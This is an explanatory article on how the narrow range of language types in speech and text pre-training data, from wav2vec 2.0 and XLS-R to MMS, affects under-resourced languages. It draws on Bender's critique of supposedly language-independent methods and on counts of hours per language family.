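# Typological narrowness in the pre-training languages of speech and language models, and its consequences for under-resourced languages

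## Pre-training and the ways in which languages differ

Speech and language models learn regularities from large collections of recordings or text. Most of that material comes from a small number of languages, many of which resemble one another in structure. Linguistic typology is the study of how languages differ in structure and how those differences are distributed across the world. A sample of languages is typologically narrow if it covers few of the structural types found in the world's languages, however many languages it contains. A model trained on a narrow sample may work badly for other languages, especially those with little data of their own. The linguist Emily Bender has also argued that methods developed on few languages carry hidden assumptions about language.

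### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a model in two stages, and the first, pre-training, uses most of the data and computing power. Text models are pre-trained on plain text, which needs no annotation because the tokens to be predicted are already in it. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Some models then predict each token from the ones before it, while others use the context on both sides to predict a token that the training program has hidden. Given "the dog chased the", a next-token model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for a probability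 of 0.1 and zero for a probability of 1.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task or one language, such as a few thousand hand-labelled sentences. It needs far less data than pre-training because the model has already learned much of what the task requires. Developers pre-train many text models on dozens or hundreds of languages together in the hope of cross-lingual transfer. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes this transfer as patterns learned in one language improving performance in others. A model's performance in a language with little text depends mostly on such transfer. A language can be missing from pre-training, from fine-tuning or from both, so the term "unseen language" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which.

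### Learning from untranscribed speech

Audio has no ready-made tokens to predict, so self-supervised speech models, which learn from recordings without transcripts, need targets that the training procedure creates. The best-known method is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI.

A first network turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, one every 20 milliseconds. Training hides about half of these vectors, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds, by replacing each with the same filler vector. A second network, a Transformer, reads the whole sequence and produces a context vector, $c_t$, for each position. These context vectors are the model's representation of the speech. A separate module replaces each original vector with the best match from a learned inventory of sound units. It picks one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations.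 The target at each hidden position is the matched unit, $q_t$.

The model does not have to reconstruct the target. It has to tell the target apart from 100 distractors, which are units taken from other hidden positions in the same recording. The loss at each hidden position is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

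where sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, and κ is a constant set to 0.1. In words: score every candidate by its similarity to the context vector, work out what share of the total score belongs to the true one, and take the negative logarithm of that share. If all 101 candidates score alike, the loss is 4.62. If the true unit has a similarity of 0.8 and every distractor 0.3, the true unit holds about 60 per cent of the total and the loss falls to 0.52. A second, smaller term in the training penalises the model for using only a few entries of the inventory.

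Two features of this design matter for language coverage. Because the distractors come from the same recording, the speaker's voice and the room noise do little to reveal the answer, so the model must rely largely on the sequence of sounds. The inventory comes from the pre-training audio, so its units reflect the languages in that audio. HuBERT, the other widely used model of this kind, has a similar architecture. *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022) describes HuBERT's method as first sorting the audio into clusters and then training the model to predict the right cluster for each hidden stretch.

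To turn such a model into a transcription system, Baevski and colleagues add one randomly initialized output layer, which assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank at each time step. They then train this layer and the Transformer beneath it on transcribed speech, using a criterion called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC adds up the probabilities of all the step-by-step sequences that yield the correct transcript after merging repeated letters and then dropping blanks, so nobody needs to mark where each letter falls in the recording.

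Researchers score the result by its error rate, which is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the system's output from a reference transcript, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "the dog chased the cat" and the system writes "the dog chase the cat", the word error rate (WER) is 1 error ÷ 5 words = 20 per cent, and the character error rate (CER) is 1 ÷ 22 = 4.5 per cent, counting spaces. The phoneme error rate (PER) is calculated the same way over speech sounds. Insertions can push any of these rates above 100 per cent. The choice of measure affects comparisons across languages. If a language expresses in one word what English says in five, one wrong suffix gives that sentence a WER of 100 per cent but raises the CER only slightly.

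Baevski and colleagues reached a WER of 4.8 per cent on clean recordings with 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio and only ten minutes of transcribed speech. This result made the method attractive for languages with few transcripts. But both sets of recordings were English audiobooks, and a separate language model trained on English text helped with the decoding. A language that lacks transcripts usually also lacks the text to train such a model. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) kept the same objective and the 100 distractors, and enlarged the model to about seven billion parameters.

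### Four contrasts between languages

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) is a database in which each chapter covers one structural feature across a sample of the world's languages. The sample size varies by chapter. Four of its features give a fair idea of how widely languages differ.

Languages differ in how much grammatical information a single word carries. English "painted" marks tense with an ending, while "will paint" uses a separate word for the future. In *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, Bickel and Nichols counted the grammatical categories expressed by the most heavily inflected verb form in each of 145 languages. Vietnamese scores 0, English 2 (tense and agreement), and Koasati, a Native American language of the southern United States, 13. Four-fifths of the sample score 4 or more, so the English verb has unusually little inflection. Low scores predominate in most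 of Eurasia and high scores in the Americas. The measure can mislead because it covers only verbs. Finnish, for example, is in the same band as English despite its many noun cases.

Word order is the second contrast. In English, "the dog bit the cat" and "the cat bit the dog" report different events. In Russian, *sobaka ukusila koshku* and *koshku ukusila sobaka* both say that the dog bit the cat, because the ending *-u* marks the cat as the object wherever it stands. Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* classifies 1,376 languages. Of these, 564 use subject-object-verb order, 488 use the English order, subject-verb-object, 95 put the verb first and the subject next, and 189 have no dominant order. Dryer objects to calling the order in this last group "free", since context usually governs the choice. The group includes Nunggubuyu in northern Australia, where most orders are common,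 and German, where strict rules switch between two orders. This contrast is connected to the first because word order and endings are often alternative ways of marking who did what to whom, as Shani and colleagues point out.

Tone is the use of pitch to tell words apart. In Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria, *bí* with high pitch means "give birth", *bī* with mid pitch means "ask" and *bì* with low pitch means "vomit". Maddieson's *Tone* counts 220 tonal languages in a sample of 527, or 42 per cent, while *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (Shen, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over 60 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from sampling, since Maddieson warns that the sample under-represents the large and mostly tonal Niger-Congo family of Africa. Virtually all African languages are tonal, but only two of the 16 Indo-European languages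 from western and central Europe in Maddieson's sample are, and those perhaps marginally. Tone is always present in the recordings used to train speech models, but it is present in the text used to train language models only if the spelling marks it, as Vietnamese spelling does and Chinese characters do not.

The last contrast is in the inventory of sounds. A click is made with two closures in the mouth; the tongue lowers between them, and air rushes in when the front closure opens. Maddieson, in *Presence of Uncommon Consonants*, finds clicks as ordinary consonants in 10 of 566 languages, all in southern and eastern Africa. One of them is Zulu, which has millions of speakers. A sound that is rare among languages can still be common in training data. The "th" sounds of English occur in only 43 of the same 566 languages, but they are frequent in the training data of any model trained on enough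 English speech.

### Families and databases

Linguists also group languages by descent. A family is a set of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, which includes English, Russian and Hindi; a language with no known relatives is an isolate. Related languages tend to have similar structures. Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023), in *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, estimated how much of the variation in each grammatical feature follows the family tree and how much follows location. The averages were 0.72 and 0.03, with the caution that the two are hard to separate because families spread through space as they split. Related languages can still differ in structure. Yoruba and Swahili both belong to Niger-Congo, but only Yoruba has tone.

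The same paper introduced Grambank, a database that codes 2,467 language varieties from 215 families and 101 isolates for 195 features of grammar, such as whether a language has definite or specific articles. Grambank is much more complete than WALS, in which Skirgård and colleagues found 84 per cent of the possible entries missing. But it covers only grammar, so WALS is still the place to look up tone and clicks.

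URIEL combines WALS and other databases into a list of numbers for each language, and a tool called lang2vec supplies typological distances calculated from those lists. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) gives three of its syntactic distances as examples: 0.22 between Danish and Norwegian, 0.59 between Danish and Spanish, and 0.69 between Danish and Japanese. Few linguists would consider Spanish and Japanese almost equally distant from Danish, which suggests reading the numbers as a rough ranking. The underlying records also have gaps, and *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) examined how these affect the meaning of URIEL's distances. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) has since expanded the typological features for 2,898 languages.

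### Little data, few languages, few types

An under-resourced language is one with little digital text, recorded speech or annotated data, however many speakers it has. Keren and colleagues, for example, report on a project that is creating speech data for up to twenty of Africa's most widely spoken languages. Maltese has only about half a million speakers, but VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament recordings, contains over 9,000 hours of untranscribed Maltese speech because Maltese is an official language of the European Union. The same corpus has no transcribed Maltese, so a language can have plenty of one kind of data and none of another. Keren and colleagues also found that inconsistent spelling was common in the transcripts they commissioned. Where a language has no settled spelling, word error rate (WER) counts legitimate variants as mistakes.

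A pre-training corpus can have too little data in a language, too few languages, or too few kinds of language, and these problems are easily confused. An invented language, Tavren, which has three tones and puts its verbs first, illustrates the difference. If a speech model pre-trains on sixty languages from every continent, but on only two hours of Tavren, the problem is too little data, and the direct remedy is to record more Tavren. If the corpus instead holds thousands of hours each of Yoruba, Irish and Japanese, and no Tavren, it has few languages but is not especially narrow, since Yoruba has tone, Irish puts the verb first and Japanese puts it last. If it holds forty Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages, again without Tavren, it has many languages but too few kinds. None of them normally puts the verb first and they have at most traces of tone, so adding ten more languages from the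 same three groups would do little for Tavren.

Real corpora rarely separate these conditions so clearly. An English-only corpus has all of them at once, so if a model pre-trained on it fails on Tavren, we can't tell which condition caused the failure. Finding the cause requires varying the number of languages while keeping the hours of data fixed, or varying the kinds of languages while keeping their number fixed.

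The number of languages in a set is only loosely connected to its typological diversity. Ploeger and colleagues surveyed 110 papers that claimed a "typologically diverse" set of languages. The share of Grambank's feature values that a set covers rises with its size, but flattens at about 40 languages. The average distance between a set's languages follows a different pattern. The most widely spaced set in the survey had only three members, North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. MKQA, a question-answering dataset of 25 languages, had an ordinary average of 0.61, partly because it includes Swedish, Danish and Norwegian as well as English, German and Dutch. But MKQA covers 89 per cent of the feature values, more than the average set, so whether a set counts as narrow depends partly on the measure. Diversity also depends on how the languages are chosen. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on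 Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and Schlichtkrull (2024) selected languages systematically on typological features and obtained more diverse samples than earlier methods did.

The VoxPopuli corpus is an example of this pattern in pre-training data. It contains about 400,000 hours of untranscribed speech in 23 languages, with at least 8,000 hours in each (Wang, Rivière et al., 2021). For a speech corpus, it covers many languages and is well balanced between them, but 19 of the 23 are Indo-European. Of the others, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian are Uralic and have elaborate noun cases, and Maltese is Semitic. None of the 23 has clicks or a tone system like that of Thai or Yoruba, though some, such as Swedish, make limited use of pitch. The corpus comes from a region where subject-verb-object order predominates, although subject-object-verb is the most common order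 in the world. Wang and colleagues left out only one official EU language, Irish, for lack of recordings. Irish is Dryer's example of a language that puts the verb first, and without it the corpus has no language in which that order is dominant.

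## Bender's argument that methods carry hidden assumptions about language

The debate over narrow language samples predates today's pre-trained models. By the 2000s most work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, had moved from hand-written grammar rules to machine learning. Many researchers saw it as an advantage that their programs contained no knowledge of any particular language. They called such methods language-independent because they thought a developer needed only Turkish training data to cover Turkish as well as English. Bender (2009), in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent*, argued that a method can still depend on the structure of a language even if it contains no rules about that language.

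### Counting words in English and Finnish

Bender's main example is the n-gram model, a language model that estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it, simply by counting. A version that looks back two words uses

$$P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2 w_3)}{\text{count}(w_1 w_2)}$$

so if a corpus contains "the dog" 400 times and "the dog chased" 20 times, "chased" gets a probability of 0.05 after "the dog". Nothing in the formula refers to English.

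The n-gram formula still works best on languages that, like English, have little inflection and fairly fixed word order. Inflection matters because the model treats every distinct word form as an unrelated symbol. Apart from possessives, the English noun "house" has two forms. A Finnish noun has about thirty (two numbers times some fifteen cases) before any possessive endings. For example, *talo* is "house", *talossa* is "in the house" and *taloissa* is "in the houses". If a corpus mentions houses 1,000 times, each English form has 500 examples on average and each Finnish form has 33, and the counts for three-word sequences are lower still. The model also can't learn what *-ssa* contributes, because the ending never appears apart from a noun, whereas English "in" appears as a separate word thousands of times.

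Word order matters because the model can link two words only if both fall inside its window. In "bit the cat", the English verb and its object fall within three words, and most English sentences keep them similarly close. In Russian, the object may come before or after the verb, and other phrases may stand between them, so the two fall inside the window less reliably. Bender's longer version of the argument, *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (2011), adds a qualification from an earlier paper by Khudanpur. Word order within phrases is fairly stable even in languages where the phrases themselves can move, so free word order may harm the model less than expected.

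Bilmes and Kirchhoff had already partly solved the inflection problem in 2003. Their factored language models represent each word as a bundle of features, such as its stem and its ending, so the model can pool its counts for an ending across many nouns. Bender regards this method as more language-independent because it contains more linguistic knowledge, whereas the field assumed that such knowledge made methods less language-independent. The method relies on the general fact, rather than a grammar of Finnish, that some languages put into endings what others put into separate words.

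### A segmentation algorithm in four languages

The sparse counts of n-gram models were well known by 2009. Bender's other example is less obvious, and it comes from work that she praises. In 2007, Dasgupta and Ng published an algorithm that splits words into roots and affixes without any labelled examples. They tested it on English, Bengali, Finnish and Turkish, which cover three language families and very different amounts of inflection. On Finnish and Turkish it beat the best systems from a 2006 competition, but its F-scores of 66.5 for Finnish and 66.2 for Turkish were still much lower than its 79.4 for English. The F-score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of a system's answers that are right and recall *R* is the share of the right answers that it finds.

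The algorithm first looks for words that also occur inside longer words. If its word list contains "walk" and "walking", it extracts *-ing* as a possible suffix. English verbs often appear bare, so this step finds many such pairs. In Turkish, a bare verb root occurs only as a familiar command. In Finnish, it occurs in a few contexts, such as negated present-tense sentences, and some classes of verb never appear bare. Many roots in these languages therefore never appear alone.

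A further step handles spelling changes where root and affix meet, but only when the root changes and the suffix does not, as in "happy" and "happiness". In Turkish and Finnish, the vowels of many suffixes change to match the vowels of the root. The Turkish plural ending is *-ler* in *evler* ("houses") and *-lar* in *kitaplar* ("books"). An algorithm designed for constant suffixes would count these as two different endings and split the evidence between them.

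Bender writes "I speculate" and offers this account for at least some of the gap. She did not run the experiment that would check it, which is to let the algorithm treat *-ler* and *-lar* as one suffix and see how much of the 13-point difference goes away. Other explanations therefore remain possible. For example, Turkish words tend to contain more affixes than English ones, so each word offers more chances of a mistake.

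### When uneven results point to the design

Bender argues from these cases that when a supposedly language-independent system does not work equally well across languages, its design probably contains implicit assumptions about language structure. She calls this, metaphorically, overfitting to the development languages. A model ordinarily overfits by learning chance patterns in its training sample, whereas here the developers overfit, because they choose features by intuition, test the results on the languages they know, and keep whatever raises the score. The longer paper calls this intuition "tacit linguistics".

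She also concedes that a task can be harder in one language than in another. Her example is converting letters to sounds, which is difficult in English because the spelling is so irregular. Two systems for this task from 2008 did worse on English than on German, Dutch or French, but this doesn't suggest that their designers had overfitted to German.

The concession weakens Bender's inference more than she acknowledges. If languages differ in difficulty, a gap in scores could come from a harder language or a badly fitted method, and even a perfect method might not perform equally well on every language. (In 2011 Bender relaxed her standard slightly, to "equally (or nearly equally)" well.) She replies that developers may not simply assume that difficulty explains a gap, and must look for design assumptions that fail in the language with the lower score. That is a sensible rule, but it does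 not establish that they will find any. Useful evidence would be a design change that narrows the gap, as factored models were meant to do for inflected languages. Whether some languages are inherently harder to model is a separate question, which later experiments on text models have tried to answer.

### The languages in the conference papers

Testing methods on many kinds of language would expose their hidden assumptions. To see whether researchers were doing this, Bender reviewed all 119 long papers from the 2008 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Ninety-five studied a single language or language pair. Sixteen claimed explicitly that their methods would carry over to other languages, but only seven of those had tried more than one.

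Some papers treated several languages separately, which gave 128 single-language studies. English accounted for 63 per cent of them and the Indo-European family for 85 per cent. Every study of a language pair included English. The papers covered six of the 94 language families in the reference catalogue Ethnologue, or seven by Bender's 2011 recount, which added Finnish from a translation study. None covered Niger-Congo or Austronesian, which together have more than 2,700 languages.

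The 2011 paper added the 98 regular papers from the 2009 meeting of the ACL's European chapter (EACL), with similar results. English made up a smaller share of the single-language studies (55 per cent), but Indo-European languages made up a larger share (91 per cent). Three EACL papers covered a hundred or more languages or language pairs. But across both conferences, only two of the 217 papers came close to what Bender considers a proper test, in which the developers hold back some languages until the end, all of them different in type and family from the ones they worked with.

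The survey is good evidence that the field had not checked its claims. It is not evidence that the methods failed elsewhere, since nobody had looked. It also covers only two consecutive years, and a reviewer pointed out to Bender that the position might already have been improving. Later counts suggest otherwise. Bender's 2019 essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, quotes figures by Sabrina Mielke for the share of ACL papers that dealt with English: 87 per cent in 2004, 87 in 2008, 86 in 2012 and 90 in 2016. (Mielke's 2008 figure is higher than Bender's because Mielke divided by papers and Bender by studies.)

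### Bender's remedies

Bender proposes two remedies, which can be adopted separately. The first is to use typology in design. She borrows a description of typology as the study of "what's where why", and thinks that developers need the "what" and the "where". Knowing what varies between languages tells them which properties of English a method may depend on, and lets them build a system with different settings for, say, heavily and lightly inflected languages. Knowing where each type occurs lets them look up a new language in a database such as WALS and choose the settings. By her definition, a system with settings for each type of language is language-independent if it first identifies the type of its input, but one with separate settings for each known language is not. She thinks this approach takes little work, because typologists have already done the research and the range of variation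 is bounded. For instance, WALS sorts ways of negating a clause into a handful of types, and all the languages in that sample use a dedicated word or affix for it.

The other remedy is to evaluate methods on languages from different types and families, since even a large number of languages is not enough if they are all related. In the 2011 paper, Bender turned both remedies into a list of dos and don'ts for authors and reviewers. She advised authors to say which set of languages a method is meant for, test any claim of generality on several languages, avoid testing only on relatives of the development language, analyse errors by typological property where results differ, and talk to linguists. She advised reviewers to stop demanding results on the usual languages for the sake of comparison. She also recognised why people might not comply: funders favour particular languages, annotated data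 for the rest is scarce, and shared test sets make papers comparable.

To researchers who say that their method can be "applied" to other languages, Bender answered that the software may well run on those languages, but that this does not mean it works.

### Whether authors name their languages

The first item on the 2011 list was to name the language studied, even if it is English. Of the 45 EACL papers that studied only English, 33 never said so, and readers had to infer it from the examples or the cited datasets. Bender compared this omission, which makes a result look general, to scientists' avoidance of "I", which makes a procedure look objective.

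The advice had little visible effect for eight years. In 2019 several researchers independently began to call it the Bender Rule, which came to be worded as "always name the language(s) you're working on", with the hashtag #BenderRule. In a later talk, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Bender recalls that she "made a pest of" herself at a conference that year by asking speakers which language their work was on. Her essay in The Gradient lists ways in which English is unusual. Besides its limited inflection and rigid word order, it has a long-standardised spelling that marks word boundaries with spaces, its letters are on every computer, and it has vast amounts of training data. It is also spoken, not signed. She notes that deep learning models which read groups of characters have reduced but not removed the difficulty with inflection.

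Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) made the largest check on the rule in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*. They collected nearly 14,000 papers from ACL meetings since 1979 and from LREC, a conference on language resources, since 2000, and read a sample of 970 by hand. In the LREC sample, 90 per cent of papers named their language. In the ACL sample, 55 per cent did, 32 per cent should have but did not, and the rule did not apply to the other 13 per cent, mostly because the work was theoretical. Wherever a reader could work out the missing language, it was English. The count was generous, since a single mention anywhere in a paper was enough.

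Ducel and colleagues trained a classifier on the sample to label the remaining papers. They found that the ACL share mostly stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for four decades, with a rise in 2020. The rise may be a response to Bender's essay, but one year of data is too little to tell.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) provides a later count from a narrower field, research on the safety of large language models. It reviewed nearly 300 papers from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. Of the papers that dealt only with English, 50.6 per cent never named it, while every paper on another language or on several languages named the languages it covered. So the habit has persisted despite the hashtag, at least in that field. Even papers that claim typological diversity sometimes leave out the names of their languages, as did four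 of the 110 in the survey by Ploeger and colleagues.

Because some papers on English don't name the language, counting languages by searching papers for their names, as in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023), probably underestimates the share of English. Reading the papers does not fully solve the problem. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction* (2026), Gagnier and Kirubakaran each labelled the same 431 papers and agreed on the exact set of languages in only 73 per cent of them.

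Bender also wrote that reviewers treat work on English as general but work on other languages as "language specific" and so less important. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, using 15,645 reviews from six rounds of reviewing at major NLP conferences. They had experts label 529 passages, chose the language model that agreed best with the experts, and ran it on the rest. The model flagged bias about the language studied in 14.8 per cent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, against 0.4 per cent for papers on English.

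Those figures include undeserved praise, for instance for choosing an under-resourced language. For negative comments alone, the shares are about 10.5 and 0.35 per cent, still a thirtyfold difference. Most of the reviews were of accepted papers, so the true rate may be higher. But the model had only the title, abstract and review, so it may have been wrong about what some authors claimed.

The most common complaint in these reviews, found in about two-thirds of the negative ones on papers about a single language other than English, was that the results had not been shown to hold in other languages, although the papers had never claimed that they would. Bender also asks for testing across languages, but only when a paper claims generality. A paper that makes claims only about Korean does not need a test on Japanese, but a paper that uses English data without naming the language and presents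 its method as a method for language in general does need testing on other languages.

### From methods to pre-training data

Bender's two papers deal only with how people design and evaluate methods. The concern about pre-training is with what goes into the training data, and it does not follow from her argument without a further premise.

In Bender's examples, no knowledge passes from one language to another. Developers build a new n-gram model for each language, so the Finnish model learns from Finnish text. It still does badly, because counting whole words suits Finnish poorly. The segmentation algorithm likewise found its Turkish affixes in a Turkish word list. A pre-trained model, by contrast, may serve some languages badly because of what it has learned from others, even if its method suits every language equally well. A developer could apply a neutral method to the forty European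 languages of the earlier example and still get a model that is useless for Tavren. Conversely, a method that suits English better than Tavren might do tolerably well on Tavren with enough Tavren data.

The extension depends on two claims. The first is that a model acquires expectations from its pre-training languages that fit the structure of those languages in particular. The second is that these expectations persist when the model is fine-tuned for a language of a different type, or used on one without fine-tuning, so that its performance depends on which kinds of language it has seen as well as on the amount of data. If the second claim is false, typological narrowness hardly matters, because a little fine-tuning would remove its effects, and the way to help under-resourced languages would be to collect more data of any kind.

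There is some reason to believe the first part, because wav2vec 2.0, for example, learns its sound units from the pre-training audio. The second part is harder to judge. Speech in any language comes from a human vocal tract, and much of what a model learns from Spanish may be just as useful for Yoruba. Only experiments that vary the pre-training languages can show how much of it transfers.

Bender came closest to the extension in a 2019 essay in The Gradient. She warns that models trained on the speech, text or signing of one population will not necessarily work for others, even within what people consider one language. She recommends data statements, which she and Batya Friedman had proposed, in which developers record whose language went into a dataset and why they chose it. This is a general claim about training data that makes no use of typology. Her other remark on the subject is that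 the language model BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English, and that most languages are left out if the field values only methods that need so much text. That problem does not depend on grammatical differences between languages.

### Typological knowledge as a remedy

Since 2009, developers have found an alternative to Bender's first remedy. They pre-train one model on a hundred languages and rely on it to learn the similarities between them. If it can do that from raw text, it doesn't need typological data from WALS.

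Bjerva and Augenstein (2021) examined this in *Does Typological Blinding Impede Cross-Lingual Sharing?* using multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on many languages. They added small classifiers to predict each language's WALS features from the model's representations. In one condition, they trained the model to make these predictions easier. In the other, which they call blinding, they reversed the sign of the training signal so that the model learned to hide the features. They then measured performance in 40 languages on four tasks, including labelling each word's part of speech.

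On that task the unmodified system was right 86.8 per cent of the time. Hiding word-order features lowered this to 85.3 per cent, and hiding features of word structure lowered it to 85.0. Hiding features of the sound system, which should be irrelevant to written text, made almost no difference (86.7). Supplying the information explicitly helped very little, giving 87.2 per cent at best. The system also learned how much to share between each pair of languages. The correlation between this sharing and structural similarity was 0.43. It fell to 0.31 when word order was hidden and rose to 0.52 when the system was trained to predict word order.

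So the model had learned typological information and was using it, which supports Bender's view that structure matters. But it had learned this without help, which weakens the practical case for supplying the information. Bjerva and Augenstein call the damage from blinding severe. A loss of 1.8 points seems modest, but it was significant, and both blinding conditions lowered accuracy in every language family. However, a model can learn a language's structure from text only if there is text. Bjerva and Augenstein suggest that typological records may be more useful for under-resourced languages, which often have an entry in WALS even when they have hardly any text. They did not test this, and WALS has many gaps.

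One response to the gaps is to predict the missing values from the known ones. This is possible because typological features are correlated. For example, languages that put the object after the verb usually put relative clauses after the noun. Bender mentioned this approach with approval in 2011, citing a statistical model by Daumé and Campbell, and over the next decade it grew into a small research area with a shared task. Bjerva, one of the area's leading contributors, came to reject most of this work. *The Role of Typological Feature Prediction in NLP and Linguistics* (Bjerva, 2024) examines the arguments for such predictions, including the argument that they fill gaps in the databases. Some gaps exist for good reason. For example, a feature about nasal vowels in West Africa has no values for languages elsewhere. Many other gaps are easy to fill, but linguists already know the missing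 facts. Languages with rare combinations of features are harder to predict, and on these the best systems in the shared task reached only about 65 per cent accuracy.

Bjerva also surveyed 34 linguists, most of them typologists, whom these predictions are supposed to help. They rated kinds of prediction from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (highly useful). The usual method, prediction from other known features, got a median rating of 2, while prediction from written grammars, transcribed texts or recordings got 4. The respondents rated the importance of explaining each prediction at 5. The sample is small, and people who answer such a survey may well have strong views on the topic, but the answers fit the accuracy figures.

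Bjerva thinks that improving NLP systems is probably the only valid reason to predict typological features, and he describes the benefits so far as limited and sporadic. Researchers who look for the best language to transfer from often end up with pairs that typology does not explain. They can also be too quick to find typological reasons for a poor result. One group had suggested that multilingual BERT did badly on Yoruba because Yoruba has a base-20 number system and the model's main training languages use base 10, but Bjerva suspects this is little more than a coincidence.

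This critique applies to systems that choose their settings by language type, because they require the type of each new language. The predictions are least reliable for languages with unusual combinations of features, which are also the languages for which a system designed around English most needs the right settings. Much of Bender's position is unaffected, since developers can check whether a method relies on bare verb roots, or pick test languages from different families, without predicted features.

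Even correct entries can mislead such a system, because many databases give a language one value where speakers use several. In French, some adjectives come before the noun and others after it, and counts from annotated text in 100 languages show that such mixtures are common. The linguists in Bjerva's survey likewise complained that a truthful entry would often read "language X has category Y, but …".

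## Counts of the languages in pre-training corpora

The choice of pre-training languages matters if a model learns expectations from them. Developers of speech corpora often publish the number of hours in each language, so anyone can check the mix. Web text is harder to audit because a program has to predict the language of each page.

### Speech corpora

Storey, Harte and Bell (2025) point out in *Language Bias in Self-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pre-trained only on English. Developers have still used English-only models as a starting point for transcribing other languages.

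Meta's *XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the wav2vec 2.0 method to many more languages. Its training data combines five public corpora into 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. English accounts for 69,493 hours, or 15.9 per cent, and the 24 languages with the most audio account for 98 per cent. Those 24 are the 23 European languages of VoxPopuli and Kinyarwanda, a Bantu language of Rwanda with 1,199 hours. Another 17 languages have between 100 and 1,000 hours, and the remaining two-thirds have 100 or fewer. Esperanto, an invented language, has more audio (97 hours) than Arabic (95) or Hindi (65).

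Adding up the hours that Babu and colleagues list for each language gives these totals by family:

| Family | Entries in the list | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 64 | 379,750 | 87.1% |
| Uralic | 4 | 42,050 | 9.6% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 7 | 10,030 | 2.3% |
| All others | 53 | 4,310 | 1.0% |

Exactly half of the entries are Indo-European, but they account for 87 per cent of the audio. The Uralic hours are nearly all Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, and the Afro-Asiatic hours are nearly all Maltese.

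The same list can be sorted by structure. Languages that normally use subject-object-verb order make up 41 per cent of Dryer's survey, but those in XLS-R's data, such as Persian, Turkish, Hindi and Tamil, have roughly 2,800 hours, less than 1 per cent of the total. Tonal languages make up 42 per cent of Maddieson's sample but have about half of one per cent of the hours, excluding European languages that make limited use of pitch, and half of that is Kinyarwanda. Languages that put the verb first have about a quarter of one per cent, nearly half of it Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria. Zulu, with 56 hours, is the only language with clicks. These totals are approximate because linguists classify some of the languages differently, but no reasonable reclassification would bring any of them near the worldwide proportions.

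The imbalance comes mostly from two sources. One is VoxPopuli, which supplies 372,000 of the hours. Wang and colleagues built it from European Parliament recordings made between 2009 and 2020, including the interpreters' audio as well as the original speeches. One speech in German therefore also yields audio in Maltese, Latvian and the other official languages. As a result, VoxPopuli is spread very evenly across its languages, and much of the audio in the smaller ones is probably interpreters talking about parliamentary business.

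The other source is Multilingual LibriSpeech, about 50,000 hours of audiobooks that volunteers recorded for the LibriVox project. In *MLS*, Pratap, Xu and colleagues (2020) found 71,507 hours of English on LibriVox, 3,287 of German and 98 of Japanese. They chose eight languages, all European, that had enough audio and whose book texts they could find. After matching the audio to the texts, they had 44,660 hours of English for training and about 6,000 for the other seven languages together. The Polish training set has 104 hours from only 11 readers, so even a fair number of hours may contain very few voices.

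The hours overstate the imbalance during training, because Babu and colleagues did not sample recordings in proportion to their length. Within each corpus, the probability of drawing language $l$ was

$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n_l$ is the number of hours in that language, $N$ is the total, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the draws would follow the hours, and at $\alpha = 0$ every language would come up equally often. At 0.5, a language with 100 times as much audio as another comes up 10 times as often. In Multilingual LibriSpeech this lowers the English share from 88 to about 53 per cent.

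Babu and colleagues then applied the same rule to the corpora, treating each as a language. Based on the published sizes, VoxPopuli and Multilingual LibriSpeech hold 97 per cent of the hours but supply about 81 per cent of the training samples. So the model's training was less European than the hours suggest, but still heavily European. The rule repeats the 56 hours of Zulu more often, but adds no new speakers or words.

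### More languages in later speech corpora

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) raised the number of pre-training languages to 1,406, mostly by adding recordings of the New Testament. These recordings total 55,000 hours in 1,362 languages, an average of 40 hours each. But the whole pre-training set is 491,000 hours, and VoxPopuli and Multilingual LibriSpeech still make up 86 per cent of it. Under the sampling rule above, these two European corpora supply roughly two-thirds of the training samples. An elevenfold increase in the number of languages thus reduced their share by only about ten percentage points in hours and fifteen in samples.

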